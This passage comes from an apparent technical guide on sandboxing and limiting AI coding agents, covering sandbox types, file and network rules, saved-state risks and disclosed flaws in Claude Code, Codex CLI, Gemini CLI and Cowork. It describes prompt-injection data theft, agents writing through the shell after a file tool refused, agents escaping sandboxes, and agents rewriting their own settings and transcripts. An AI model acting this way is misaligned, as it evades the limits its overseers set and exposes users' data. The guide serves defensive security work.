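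The first two rows of the table concern the same package but need different limits. A rule at the code-hosting service can keep the package out of the product, but the package may run on the laptop before that rule applies. The Binance engineer's computer was compromised at this stage, before anyone proposed a change to the company's code.

Without any of these limits, one planted sentence could lead to a stolen login key or a harmful change in the shared code. Even with all of them, the agent can still waste time and propose a bad fix. The most it can complete itself is a harmful draft, but the blast radius is larger because a colleague might approve that draft. The agent might also be able to disclose source code through the code-hosting service, because the egress rules have to allow that service's address.

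### How build systems enlarge the agent's power

An agent that can only draft code changes may still trigger actions in other systems. Many companies automatically compile and test proposed changes in CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) pipelines, which may also release finished code. Goel (2026), in *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, argues that these pipelines amplify an agent's privileges. The agent may run in a tight sandbox, but the pipeline it triggers runs elsewhere, often with production credentials, wider network access and permission to deploy software.

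If the agent writes a script and the pipeline runs it, the script has rights that the agent never had. A failed job might print a secret key in its log, where an agent with permission to read logs could see it. Goel also warns that an agent able to trigger several pipelines in sequence might bypass an approval that normally comes before deployment.

Suppose the agent working on the parser bug edits a test and opens its draft pull request, and the pipeline automatically runs the edited test before any colleague has looked at the change. A rule that requires approval before merging would come too late. The company needs a limit in the pipeline itself, such as running unreviewed changes without production credentials and requiring a separate decision before deploying anything.

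Goel tested four risks with a simple agent built on GPT-5.1, an older OpenAI model, running each scenario ten times without defences. In the pipeline scenario, scripts sent out secrets in all ten runs. This mainly confirms that a pipeline with access to secrets will run an unsafe script if nothing checks it. In another scenario, the agent only needed to read and write files, but in four of the ten runs it used the shell, a much more powerful tool that runs arbitrary commands. We can't infer a rate for commercial products from ten runs of one experimental agent, but the results are a reason to base a threat model on the tools an agent has rather than the ones its task seems to need.

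### Looking for what the model leaves out

OpenAI lists eight classes of failure to test, several of which barely arise in the parser case. In memory poisoning, planted text gets into notes or other saved context and influences later tasks, possibly for other users. In runaway execution, an agent repeats actions until they disrupt a service or run up a large bill. An agent or attacker might also weaken the controls or alter the records of what happened. OpenAI also cites the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* as one of the frameworks now being extended to agents. It comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks.

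Anthropic points out a risk when agents delegate work. A helper agent can read an untrusted web page and return only the facts, which keeps the page's text away from the main agent. But if the main agent trusts the helper's report more than it would trust the page, an attacker who influences the helper benefits from that extra trust. The threat model should therefore trace information to its original source, even when it arrives from another of the company's agents.

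OpenAI recommends starting with individual components rather than the whole system, such as the agent's credentials, its tools, the environment it runs in, and the points where other software checks its requests. For each credential, a company should ask which services a thief could affect with it and how narrower rights would reduce the damage. A company that asked this about every credential on an employee's computer, and not just those issued to an agent, would also cover the deployment token that the Binance attackers found.

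## Choose where the agent's code runs

In the parser example, the first independent limit was a sandbox that keeps the developer's login key away from the agent's commands. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much the confined code shares with the host, the computer it runs on, and above all in whether it shares the kernel. The kernel is the core of the operating system. Programs use system calls to ask it to open files, start processes and send network traffic. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and a flaw in the code behind one of them can let a program take over the whole machine, including any sandbox that the kernel enforces.

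### Rules for ordinary processes

The lightest sandboxes run the agent's commands as ordinary processes and have the host's kernel enforce extra rules on them. macOS has a built-in framework for this, Seatbelt. On Linux, sandboxes combine several tools. Landlock limits which files and network ports a process can use, and seccomp blocks selected system calls. Bubblewrap starts a program with a restricted view of the computer's files, processes and network. Claude Code and Codex both use Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux, according to Anthropic and OpenAI's *Sandbox*. Windows had no ready-made equivalent, so OpenAI built its own.

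*Landlock* (Salaün, 2026) explains how the Linux kernel applies such rules. Suppose the rules allow reading and writing in the parser's project folder, and reading in the system folders that hold programming tools. When the agent runs a command to read the parser's source file, the kernel checks the file's permission bits as usual. Landlock also checks for a rule that allows reading, either on the file itself or on any folder above it. The kernel opens the file only if both checks pass, as they do here.

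If the same command tries to read the developer's login key, the permission bits still allow it, because the developer owns the file. But no Landlock rule grants access to the key's folder, so the read fails. The key is protected only if whoever wrote the rules left that folder out. The sandbox that Anthropic first shipped with Claude Code restricted writing and network access but allowed reading, so it would not have blocked this read.

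A process can restrict itself with Landlock without administrator rights. Every process it starts inherits the rules, and none of them can remove a rule, only add stricter ones. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* explains that an agent's harness can inspect a command before running it, but can't monitor or control any program the command then starts. Operating system rules such as Landlock's apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

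Landlock denies only the kinds of access that its ruleset names, so it allows any that the sandbox's maker forgot. A more basic limit is that the command still makes system calls directly to the host's kernel. gVisor's developers, who offer an alternative, describe such a program as "only one system call away from host compromise". Blocking some system calls leaves less of the kernel open to attack, but the filter has to permit everything the program legitimately needs. It is hard to keep the filter narrow for a coding agent, which may run any compiler, package manager or test suite.

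Claude Code's built-in sandbox, like the Codex sandbox that Bolin described, covers only shell commands and the processes they start, according to Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*. The tools that read and edit files run in Claude Code's own process, under its permission rules, and MCP servers and hooks run on the host without any such limits. Anthropic also offers a separate runtime, still a research preview, that runs all of Claude Code under the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap rules.

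Other developers have taken the same approach with general-purpose assistants, because adding security to a finished agent is difficult and error-prone. Pirch and colleagues call these products wrappers. The one wrapper among the four agents they examined had file controls that were no better separated than those of the other three. An organisation therefore needs to check which processes a wrapper confines.

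### Containers

A container packages a program with the files it needs and runs it with a separate view of files, processes and the network. Docker is the best-known tool for making containers. Development teams like containers because they give everyone the same set-up, and many teams already use them to build and test software. A program in a container can't see the host's files unless someone shares them.

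On Linux, containers use much the same kernel features as process sandboxes, and they also share the host's kernel. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) tested five sandbox products on one Linux server. Only one used ordinary containers, and the kernel version reported inside it was identical to the host's because they shared a kernel. Code in every container on the machine can therefore reach an unpatched flaw in that kernel, a risk also noted in *Tracekit Box* (2026).

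On a Mac, Docker runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine, so they share that machine's kernel rather than the Mac's. A flaw in the Linux kernel would expose the other containers, but an attacker would still have to escape the virtual machine to reach the Mac.

### gVisor and WebAssembly

gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is itself an ordinary program, which handles the sandboxed program's system calls with its own version of Linux's functions. If a command asks for its process number, the Sentry answers from its own list without contacting the host. If a command opens a project file, the Sentry can't open it directly. It passes the request to a companion process called the Gofer, which handles access to files outside the sandbox.

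The Sentry and the host's kernel share no code, so an attacker would need a separate flaw in each to break out. But programs can't use any Linux feature that the Sentry lacks. gVisor also doesn't prevent side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from how a shared processor behaves. An attacker who takes over the program still has whatever access the sandbox's owner gave that program.

gVisor's developers say it keeps the security benefits of a virtual machine. NVIDIA is more cautious, recommending it over sandboxes that fully share the kernel but warning that its guarantees are different and may be weaker than those of full virtualisation. Anthropic trusts it enough to run code for claude.ai, its chat service, on servers that many customers share.

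WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs, which a runtime executes. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) proposes it for agents in finance. Each program gets one block of memory and can't access memory outside it. The program reaches files through an interface called WASI, which uses the kind of capabilities Hardy preferred, so it can open only files in folders the runtime has given it.

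The program can't call the host's kernel directly, but a flaw in the runtime could let it escape, so the proposal's description of this isolation as "bulletproof" is too strong. The larger drawback for a coding agent is that tools must first be compiled for WebAssembly. This suits small, self-contained tools better than a developer's usual compilers and test programs.

### Virtual machines

A virtual machine (VM) has its own kernel, and the processor's hardware isolates it from the host. A microVM is a stripped-down VM with few simulated devices, so it starts faster and has less for an attacker to exploit. Firecracker, which Amazon uses to run its cloud customers' code, is a common choice. *Tracekit Box* uses it because it starts quickly enough to give every job a fresh VM, and because the host controls exactly which communication channels the VM gets.

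*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) describes a microVM sandbox for coding agents on Macs. When a command in the sandbox opens the parser's source file, its system call goes to the VM's own small Linux kernel. The file is in a folder shared from the Mac, so the kernel sends a request to the virtual machine monitor, the program on the Mac that runs the VM. The monitor has macOS open the file, then passes the contents back. If the command tries to open the login key instead, the VM's kernel looks on the VM's own disk and finds no such file.

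A command that exploits a flaw in the VM's kernel gains control of the VM but not of the Mac. It would need a second flaw, in the monitor or the file-sharing software, to break out of the VM. Even without one, it can read, change or delete anything in the shared folder and send out whatever the network rules allow.

A VM also uses more computing resources, because it needs its own memory and has to start a whole operating system. SideKernel runs Linux, so a developer can't use it to test a native Mac app. A VM's isolation also keeps out the company's endpoint monitoring software, so security staff see much less of what the agent does.

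### What isolation costs

A common objection to containers and VMs is that they are slow. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock* that an agent may run dozens of short commands a minute, so a few hundred milliseconds of extra delay on each is noticeable. They built Sandlock, a process sandbox for Linux that needs no administrator rights. Wang works at Multikernel Technologies, which publishes the tool.

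Some of Sandlock's rules are fixed before a command starts, such as which folders the command may read and which system calls it may never make. The kernel enforces these on its own, using Landlock and seccomp. Other decisions depend on what the command does, such as which address it contacts or which part of a website it requests. For these, the kernel pauses the system call and notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The supervisor can allow the call, refuse it or carry it out for the command. If Sandlock can't make a decision safely, it refuses.

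A common mistake in supervisors like this one is to check a value that the command can still change before the kernel uses it. To avoid this, when a command asks to connect to an address, Sandlock copies the address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection itself.

Run-time decisions are useful because the access an agent needs changes during a task. Installing packages requires network access, but running the tests afterwards often doesn't. Sandlock can detect when the tests start and withdraw network access for the rest of the run. Wang and Zheng warn against blocking a program by name, since hostile code can use a different name. They treat the name as a signal for tightening the rules that the kernel enforces.

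In their tests, Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the startup time of a simple command, and Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock overall. They also ran Redis, a database that keeps its data in memory, for 100,000 requests at a time. Redis handled about 75,200 writes a second in Sandlock and 75,500 without a sandbox, a difference smaller than the normal variation between runs. In Docker, it ran at about 76% of its speed without a sandbox.

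The Redis test used Sandlock's fixed rules, so it is weak evidence of how much time consulting the supervisor adds. In a separate test, where both ends of a connection ran in Sandlock and the supervisor handled each message, a short exchange took 55 microseconds instead of 20. This is still negligible next to a call to a language model, which takes at least a tenth of a second. Sandlock blocked or allowed access correctly in all ten functional checks, but none of these was a serious attempt to break out. Python, Node and two other common tools ran unmodified once they had access to their temporary folders. Nobody has yet tested a wide range of tools.

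The table gives approximate start-up times from Wang and Zheng, and the number of different host system calls that Andronchik and Lokhmakov recorded while each type of sandbox ran a short data-analysis script. A sandbox that makes fewer kinds of system call generally exposes less of the host's kernel.

| Type of sandbox | Start-up time | Different host system calls |
|---|---|---|
| Sandlock | 6 ms | Not tested |
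| Bubblewrap and similar tools | 30 ms | Not tested |
| Firecracker and other microVMs | 100 ms (Firecracker) | 8–25 |
| gVisor | 200 ms | 41 |
| Container | 300 ms | 62 |

Neither column is precise enough to rank products. Wang and Zheng describe start-up tests only for Sandlock and Docker, and don't explain where the other start-up times come from. The system calls are those that an ordinary script caused, and an attacker could try others.

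Start-up time also matters less if commands share a sandbox. SideKernel starts one VM for a whole session, so the developer waits once rather than for every command. NVIDIA says the overhead of virtualisation is often modest compared with the time spent waiting for the model.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for gVisor in a healthcare deployment. gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to each new network connection, while the model took 500–3,000 milliseconds to respond. Reading files in sequence took 20–40% longer, but this hardly affected those agents because they spent most of their time waiting for the model. A coding agent that compiles a large project reads far more files and would probably slow down noticeably.

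### Why a shared kernel matters more now

Wang and Zheng recommend a microVM when one machine runs hostile code from several customers, and they assume that the host's kernel has no flaw an attacker can use. That assumption used to be fairly safe for an ordinary laptop, because finding a new kernel flaw took rare skill that few attackers would use against one developer. Better models make that skill easier to obtain. An agent also has an advantage over most attackers because it is already allowed to run arbitrary code on the machine.

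Andronchik and Lokhmakov cite tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Its best run completed 22 steps, and its results kept improving as the researchers gave it more computing time. Newer models have since overtaken it. Most steps in such an attack don't involve kernels, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that models are getting better at finding and combining weaknesses.

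According to Prasakis, the agents that attacked Hugging Face found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities to get out of their sandbox and onto the internet. They bypassed network controls, so a separate kernel might not have stopped them. But the case shows that agents may look for flaws in their own confinement, and a process sandbox or ordinary container lets them look for flaws in the host's kernel too.

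A separate kernel helps only if the software around it is sound and up to date. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the makers of the underlying isolation software usually released fixes on the day a flaw was made public through coordinated disclosure. Some sandbox products passed those fixes on at once, but one was more than 471 days behind. Customers of one hosted service couldn't tell which version they were using.

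None of the microVM products they tested used software that underwent continuous public fuzzing, which finds flaws by feeding software large amounts of malformed input. One had no published vulnerabilities, but it also had no fuzzing or academic study, so its clean record may only mean that nobody has looked for flaws. The case for a microVM therefore rests more on its design than on tests of particular products. A buyer should ask which version of the isolation software a product contains and how soon it receives fixes.

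### Sandboxes that people don't use

Before building SideKernel, Prasakis ran an informal online survey about sandboxes. Of the 80 respondents, 68 used coding agents. Of these, 26 currently used an isolation environment for them, seven had stopped using one and 35 had never used one.

The 33 current and former users could select more than one difficulty. Eight had trouble with networking, which includes reaching a test server inside the sandbox from outside it, and eight disliked having to set up their tools, settings and logins from scratch. Seven found sharing files with the host hard or slow. Only four complained that the sandbox was slow, so cutting milliseconds from the start-up time may not win over many of the others. Six of the seven people who had stopped using a sandbox said the security benefit wasn't worth the effort.

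Of the 35 who had never used a sandbox, 21 had never considered it, 11 didn't know of a good option, and only four had looked into it and found it too difficult.

The sample is small and unrepresentative. Prasakis recruited through professional contacts, a start-up community in Zurich and Georgia Tech's online forums, and a third of the agent users worked in security. Prasakis suspects that developers in general use sandboxes less. But the question may have undercounted sandbox use among the respondents. Seven of those who had "never" used an isolation environment said their agent's built-in sandbox was sufficient, so some people with a sandbox may not have counted it. The figure of 26 is better read as the number who had set up separate isolation than as the number with any protection.

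SideKernel is designed to remove the obstacles that respondents named. A developer starts it with one command, and it automatically shares the current folder with the VM. It also makes servers in the VM reachable from the Mac, saves installed tools for later sessions and keeps the agent's login on the host. Some of these features weaken the boundary between the VM and the Mac, because the agent can destroy anything in the shared folder and a malicious program in the VM can offer a service to the Mac.

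Prasakis checked five microVM sandboxes for 23 features related to these obstacles. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12. Prasakis both chose the features and judged the results. The count covers only whether a feature exists, so it doesn't show that SideKernel persuades more developers to use a sandbox. No one has formally reviewed SideKernel's security.

A weaker sandbox that starts automatically has an advantage over a microVM that users must switch on, because it also protects people who have never thought about the problem. Codex applies its sandbox by default for everyday use, but set-up problems can still get in the way. On Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, Codex may warn that bubblewrap can't work until the user loads an extra security profile. If that fails, OpenAI's instructions include an option to disable one of Ubuntu's restrictions for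 the whole computer, which lets the agent's sandbox work but weakens the computer's protection against every other program.

### Choosing a boundary

Besides speed, compatibility and strength, an organisation should consider whether the user can judge the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code originally asked for approval before writing files, running shell commands or using the network. Anthropic expected this to work because most of its users were developers who could read the commands. But users approved about 93% of the requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention as the requests increased. Adding the process sandbox reduced requests by 84%, since the agent could do routine work inside it without approval.

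That sandbox still allows exceptions. A process outside it decides whether to apply the limits to each command, so a persuasive injected instruction or a careless click can let a command run unconfined. Developers may spot a dangerous command, but Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to evaluate shell commands. It recommends a fixed, always-on boundary for them, which is why it put Cowork's code in a VM.

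These considerations suggest different starting points for different kinds of work:

| Situation | Starting point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A developer works with the agent on familiar code | The agent's built-in process sandbox | It is fast, works with local tools and needs little set-up |
| The agent works unattended | A container, VM or process sandbox around the whole agent | Nobody is there to stop actions that a sandbox for shell commands would miss |
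| The agent runs unfamiliar code, or one server runs jobs for many customers | A microVM, or gVisor where VMs are impractical | A flaw in the host's kernel is harder to reach |
| The user can't read the agent's commands | A VM that the user can't switch off | The user can't make informed exceptions |

Anthropic rates the effort of setting up Claude Code as minimal with its built-in sandbox on a Mac, medium with a ready-made development container and high with a VM. Cloud sessions avoid most of that work by running the agent in a VM on Anthropic's servers, but the code then has to be on those servers too. Organisations can also combine methods, such as by running the built-in sandbox inside a VM.

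The built-in sandbox is the only option that Claude Code can enforce itself, through settings that an administrator controls. A team can put a container's configuration in its repository, but nothing in Claude Code stops a developer from running the agent outside the container. To require a container or a VM, the company has to use its own device management tools to block Claude Code everywhere else. For the parser bug, the company might require the built-in sandbox on every laptop and reserve the VM for repositories that accept changes from strangers.

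## Limit files, saved state and network access

A sandbox enforces only the rules its owner gives it, so loose rules can undo a strong boundary. Anthropic notes in its documentation for Claude Code's sandbox that file rules and network rules depend on each other. With open network access, an agent that can read the developer's login key can send it anywhere. With loose file rules, an agent can change a file that a program outside the sandbox later runs, and that program has no network limits. The harness may later give saved notes and sessions to the model as instructions, so they need rules too.

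### Sharing folders

To fix the parser bug, the agent needs to read and write files in the project folder and read the system folders that hold programming tools. It needs nothing else in the developer's home folder. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds, but it lets them read almost the whole computer, including files that hold credentials. Anthropic supplies no built-in list of credential files to block. An administrator can block the whole home folder and then allow the project folder inside it, because a rule for a narrower path overrides a rule for a broader one.

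Cowork offers three modes for a shared folder: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. Read-only suits reference material, such as signed contracts. The no-delete mode suits a folder where the agent adds and edits documents, though it may still replace a file's contents with something useless. Administrators can list the folders that employees may share, but none of the modes protects secrets in them, because Anthropic notes that Claude can read every folder on the list. Listing the home folder would expose the login keys in it.

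Path checks also have to handle symbolic links, which are file-system entries that redirect to another location. Suppose the project folder contains a link called "docs" that leads to the folder with the developer's login key. A check that uses only the text of the path approves "docs" because it is inside the project folder. The operating system then follows the link and opens the key's folder. The check therefore has to resolve the link first and test the real location, as Cowork's does.

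Even then, another process could change the link after the check but before the file opens. Wang and Zheng's Sandlock avoids this by leaving decisions about paths to Landlock, whose rules the kernel applies as it opens the file.

Some files inside a shared folder need extra protection because programs outside the sandbox load them. A project folder may hold Claude Code's settings, a code editor's settings, or hooks for Git, the program that tracks changes to the code. An agent that could edit these might grant itself new permissions or have its own code run outside the sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox blocks commands from writing to such files, even in folders where the commands can write to other files. Users can't exempt individual files, and can lift the protection only by turning off all the sandbox's file limits.

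This protection sometimes blocks ordinary work. For example, merging two versions of a project fails if Git has to replace a protected file. Claude may then offer to run the command again outside the sandbox.

### Undoing changes

An agent with permission to edit a folder can still damage the files in it. Copy-on-write limits the damage by keeping the agent's changes separate from the originals until someone accepts them.

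In Wang and Zheng's Sandlock, when a command tries to write to the parser's source file, the supervisor outside the sandbox redirects the write to a separate folder. Later commands in the sandbox read the new version of that file and the original version of everything else, so the agent can run its tests as usual. At the end, the developer can apply the changes, discard them or keep them for inspection. A dry run shows what would change without applying anything. If the agent had disabled the security test, the developer could notice this in the list of changes and discard them all.

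Git already does some of this for source code, but not for files it doesn't track. Copy-on-write covers every file the command changes, but the supervisor has to take part in each file operation. Sandlock can avoid this by using a separate file system, BranchFS, which captures the writes itself.

Discarding the changes does not recall a sent email or withdraw a published package. Wang and Zheng suggest holding outgoing web requests until the user accepts the work, but they haven't built this. It would also be hard to use when the agent needs a response before it can continue. Li and colleagues list this as an open problem because nobody has settled what undoing should mean once an effect has left the sandbox.

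Developers can also lose work in a folder they share with an agent. If a developer edits a file after the agent has read it, the agent may overwrite the edit with a version based on the old text. In tests with scripted actions, Li and colleagues found that Claude Code's file-writing tool blocked the overwrite. The equivalent tools in Codex CLI and Gemini CLI allowed it, as did shell commands in all three products. When a real model chose the actions, it kept the intervening edit in all 99 valid runs, usually by reading the file again or adding to the end of it. The loss therefore seems rare, but most of the tools tested rely on the model's behaviour to prevent it.

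### Limits that cover one tool

File rules are much weaker if they apply to only one of the agent's tools. In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested this in Claude Code 2.1.289, Codex CLI 0.160.0 and Gemini CLI 0.62.0. All three used OpenAI's gpt-6.1-sol model and ran in containers with no internet access and no one to approve actions. They tested the default permission mode, an "edits" mode that allows file changes more freely, and a bypass mode that switches off most checks.

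In one set of runs, a script replaced the model and tried to write a file outside the project folder. This showed what each harness would block regardless of the model's behaviour.

| Product | Default and edits modes | Bypass mode, file tool | Bypass mode, shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Approval prompt held | Write succeeded | Write succeeded |
| Codex CLI | Kernel-enforced sandbox held | Write succeeded | Write succeeded |
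| Gemini CLI | File tool refused | File tool refused | Write succeeded |

Bypass mode exists to remove checks, so the writes by Claude Code and Codex CLI are unsurprising. Gemini CLI's result is more worrying because its file tool still refused, which could lead a user to think the limit was in force. When a real model chose the actions, it wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, four of them after the file tool had refused. It did this while completing its task, without any prompting from an attacker.

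Five runs are too few to establish a rate, and Li and colleagues claim only that they saw no exception. The default modes did better, but Claude Code's result depended on nobody being there to answer an approval prompt. A user who approves most requests might have allowed the write.

Claude Code's sandbox has the opposite gap because it covers only shell commands. According to Anthropic, a sandbox rule that blocks reading a folder does not stop Claude's file-reading tool from opening it, and the sandbox's list of allowed domains does not limit the tool that fetches web pages. An administrator can protect the login key from both shell commands and the file-reading tool by blocking it in the permission rules, which also apply to the sandbox.

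Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and unavailable on native Windows. If a required component is missing, Claude Code normally runs commands without the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may retry it outside. The user usually has to approve the retry, but not in bypass mode. An administrator can require the sandbox, make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and forbid retries outside it.

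Cowork divides its checks in a similar way. Its first version ran the whole agent in a virtual machine (VM), so a fault during VM startup made the product unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop onto the host and left only code execution in the VM. According to Anthropic's overview of Cowork's design, the VM now restricts commands, while the application's permission system controls which files Claude's tools can read and write. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal, but the two systems now have to enforce the same folder rules.

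The simplest way to avoid such gaps is to put the entire agent, including its harness and tools, inside one container, VM or process sandbox. Helper agents then face the same limits as their parent agent. They don't otherwise get tighter limits. In all 45 runs of a separate test, Li and colleagues found that a helper could write outside the project folder if and only if its parent could.

### Notes and resumed sessions

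Some text from an agent's session remains on disk after the session ends. Coding agents keep notes about a project, such as how to run its tests, and load them when the next session starts. Li and colleagues found that all three products added such notes to the model's input as instructions. Notes stored for the user rather than for one project appeared in every project.

If a sentence planted in the parser's repository causes the agent to write a bad note, the note can affect later work that never touches the repository. Anthropic expects this risk to grow because an increasing share of what agents read carries over between sessions. Deleting the note still leaves a copy of its text in the session's saved transcript.

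When a user resumes a session, the products also load the saved transcript, and they evidently check each record's format but not who wrote it. Li and colleagues added a forged record to saved sessions, in the format each product uses for its own records. All three products loaded it into the model's input as a message from the user, in all eight runs per product. As a control, they added records in the wrong format, and the products ignored them in all 18 runs.

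Forging a record is a more direct route than ordinary prompt injection because the record carries the user's own label, whereas text on a web page reaches the model as the output of a tool. The researchers used harmless text and showed only that the record loaded, not how often a model would obey a malicious one. An attacker would also need write access to the user's files, which is why Li and colleagues don't consider the behaviour an exploit in itself.

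However, the agent itself may have that access. In bypass mode, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt, but only because a filter rejected part of the shell command, not because the file was protected. All three products could also rewrite their own settings in bypass mode, and Gemini CLI could do so in edits mode. This happened in all five runs for each of these combinations of product and mode. The researchers did not test whether the products then applied the changed settings.

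A resumed session did not inherit its earlier permission mode in any of three runs, so resuming a session does not by itself restore bypass mode. In Claude Code, however, a scheduled task carried over. It did not run during the 200 seconds of observation, but a task that starts later with no one present should need new approval.

An organisation can reduce these risks by storing transcripts and settings where the agent's commands can't write. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to most of the folder where Claude Code keeps its own files in the user's home directory. Notes are harder to protect because the agent has to be able to write them. Li and colleagues recommend having someone review notes, recording each note's origin, and loading notes only for the tasks they concern. They also want the harness to verify a saved session before loading it and to ask again about any scheduled tasks.

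### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

A stranger can also supply saved state. Claude Code lets a team store shared settings in the project's repository, so everyone who downloads the code gets the same hooks and tools. Anyone who can change the repository can change those settings. Claude Code asks whether the developer trusts a folder before working in it, but several flaws let the settings take effect too early or with too little warning.

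Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), in *Caught in the Hook*, describe three that they found at the security company Check Point:

| Project setting | Consequence | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hook | Its command ran when the developer accepted the trust prompt, without separate approval | 21 July 2025 | 26 August 2025 |
| Automatic approval of MCP servers | A server's start-up command ran before the developer could read the prompt | 3 September 2025 | 22 September 2025 |
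| The address for requests to the model | Claude Code sent the developer's access key there before the developer answered | 28 October 2025 | 28 December 2025 |

In the hook case, the developer had agreed to trust the folder, but the prompt suggested that Claude Code would ask again before running anything. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning. For the other two flaws, it made Claude Code wait for the developer's answer before starting the servers or sending any requests.

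Donenfeld and Vanunu found that the stolen key also gave access to files the key owner's colleagues had uploaded to their shared Anthropic workspace, including files the service was not supposed to let anyone download.

Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI* describes similar mistakes, in which hooks and another setting could run code before the trust prompt appeared. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), Claude Code also checked the version of the package manager Yarn before showing that prompt. Yarn loads a project's configuration when it starts, and that configuration can run code, so even a version check could run a stranger's program.

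Claude Code versions earlier than 2.1.53 read the permission mode from the project's settings before deciding whether to show the prompt. A project could therefore select bypass mode and suppress the prompt, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-33068* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws. Gemini CLI also had flaws in how it decided which folders and tools to trust. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026) gives these flaws, which mattered most in automated runs, the maximum severity score.

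The harness should not load anything from a project, or start another program that might, until the user agrees. Anthropic now advises developers to treat opening a project like a request from the internet. But agreement is a weak safeguard when a developer downloads a repository to find out whether a change in it is safe.

Project settings should therefore have limited power even after the developer accepts the folder. From version 2.1.285, Claude Code ignores project settings that would loosen its sandbox when an administrator requires the sandbox. Donenfeld and Vanunu also recommend that teams review changes to settings as carefully as changes to code.

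### Default deny and the proxy

Under default deny, a sandbox blocks every network connection except those to destinations on an approved list, called an allowlist. Blocking only known bad addresses would not help much, because an attacker can always use a new one.

On Linux, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the internet only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. When a command tries to download a package, the proxy checks whether the server's name is on an allowlist. If it is, the proxy makes the connection. If not, Claude Code normally asks the user for permission.

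The allowlist starts empty. Tools that ignore the proxy, including most database drivers, fail to connect, so they can't get around the check. Users may then be tempted to run such a tool outside the sandbox, where it has no file or network limits.

When the sandbox asks users to approve each new destination, default deny depends on their attention. In bypass mode, Claude Code lets commands connect to hosts outside the allowlist without asking. An administrator can prevent this by turning on a strict allowlist, which blocks unlisted hosts in every mode, or by locking the list so that only the company's entries count. Anthropic notes that the strict setting covers only sandboxed commands, not the built-in web tools.

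Li and colleagues found the same division between tools in their network test. The built-in fetching tools in Claude Code and Gemini CLI checked the destination before connecting, but a scripted shell command reached an internal computer in all three products. When the model chose the actions, Codex CLI's agent connected to that computer in all five runs, Gemini CLI's in one and Claude Code's in none. The counts don't separate permission modes, so they don't show how well the default settings would have worked. In Claude Code the model never tried to connect, so its result doesn't show that the product would have blocked the connection. All three products used the same model, so the researchers suspect that the difference came from the products' instructions and tools.

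Domain names are also an imperfect way to identify a destination, because whoever controls a name can point it at a different computer, possibly one inside the company's own network. Claude Code's proxy refuses names that lead only to local addresses, such as the one cloud servers use to get information about themselves, but it allows an approved name to lead to a private company address. Sandlock instead looks up each approved name once, when the sandbox starts, and uses that address for the whole run.

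Most web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can see the host name a program asks for but not the request itself. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may be able to exploit this to reach hosts not on the list. A proxy that decrypts traffic can examine the whole request, if the programs in the sandbox accept its certificate. Sandlock can then apply rules based on the type of request and the part of the website it concerns. For instance, a company could let an agent read pages from a service but not upload anything to it.

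### How files left Cowork through an approved address

Two days after Cowork's release, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated the Cowork leak, in which files left through the approved address of Anthropic's own API. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a user shares a folder of property documents and asks Claude to analyse them using a document found online. Claude follows instructions hidden in that document and uploads a loan estimate, containing financial details and partial Social Security numbers, to the attacker's Anthropic account. Cowork never prompts the user for approval during the attack.

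PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, in this demonstration. The stronger Claude Opus 4.5 also leaked customer records in a separate test, so using a stronger model would not have been a reliable fix. Security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying flaw in Anthropic's chat product, and PromptArmor says Anthropic had acknowledged but not fixed it. PromptArmor sells protection against such risks, but Anthropic has confirmed how the leak worked in its own account.

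Cowork needs the API, so Anthropic kept the API's address on the allowlist and added a second proxy that distinguishes requests by the credential they carry.

| Request | Credential | Original proxy | Added proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cowork's normal use of Anthropic's API | The session's own token | Allows | Allows |
| Upload to an attacker's Anthropic account | The attacker's key | Allows | Blocks |
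| Upload to an unapproved website | Any | Blocks | Not involved |

The second proxy runs inside the VM because Anthropic's servers couldn't have distinguished the malicious upload from an ordinary customer storing a file with a valid key. Only software on the user's side could detect that the request came from a Cowork session to which that key didn't belong. The new proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, which might have been another way to get data out.

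Because the proxy runs inside the VM, an attacker who took control of the VM's kernel could presumably tamper with it, though the original attack needed no such control. The fix also covers only Anthropic's API. Any other approved service that accepts uploads from many customers could have the same weakness.

### What an approved domain allows

Anthropic concluded that approving a domain grants every function available there. If so, an administrator reviewing an allowlist should consider everything the agent could do at each domain, including with a credential that an attacker supplies.

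To open its draft pull request for the parser bug, the agent needs access to the code-hosting service. But approving the service's whole domain may also let the agent create a public project, comment on other projects or upload code to a stranger's account. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data leak out.

A rule that checks the type and path of each request could limit uploads to the parser's repository if the path identifies whose project will receive the data. In the Cowork case, such a rule would not have separated the two uses of Anthropic's API if both needed the same upload function, because only the credential identified the account that would receive the file. For the parser, checking only the credential isn't enough, since the developer's own token may be able to create a public project. The company needs both checks, or a token that works only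 for this repository.

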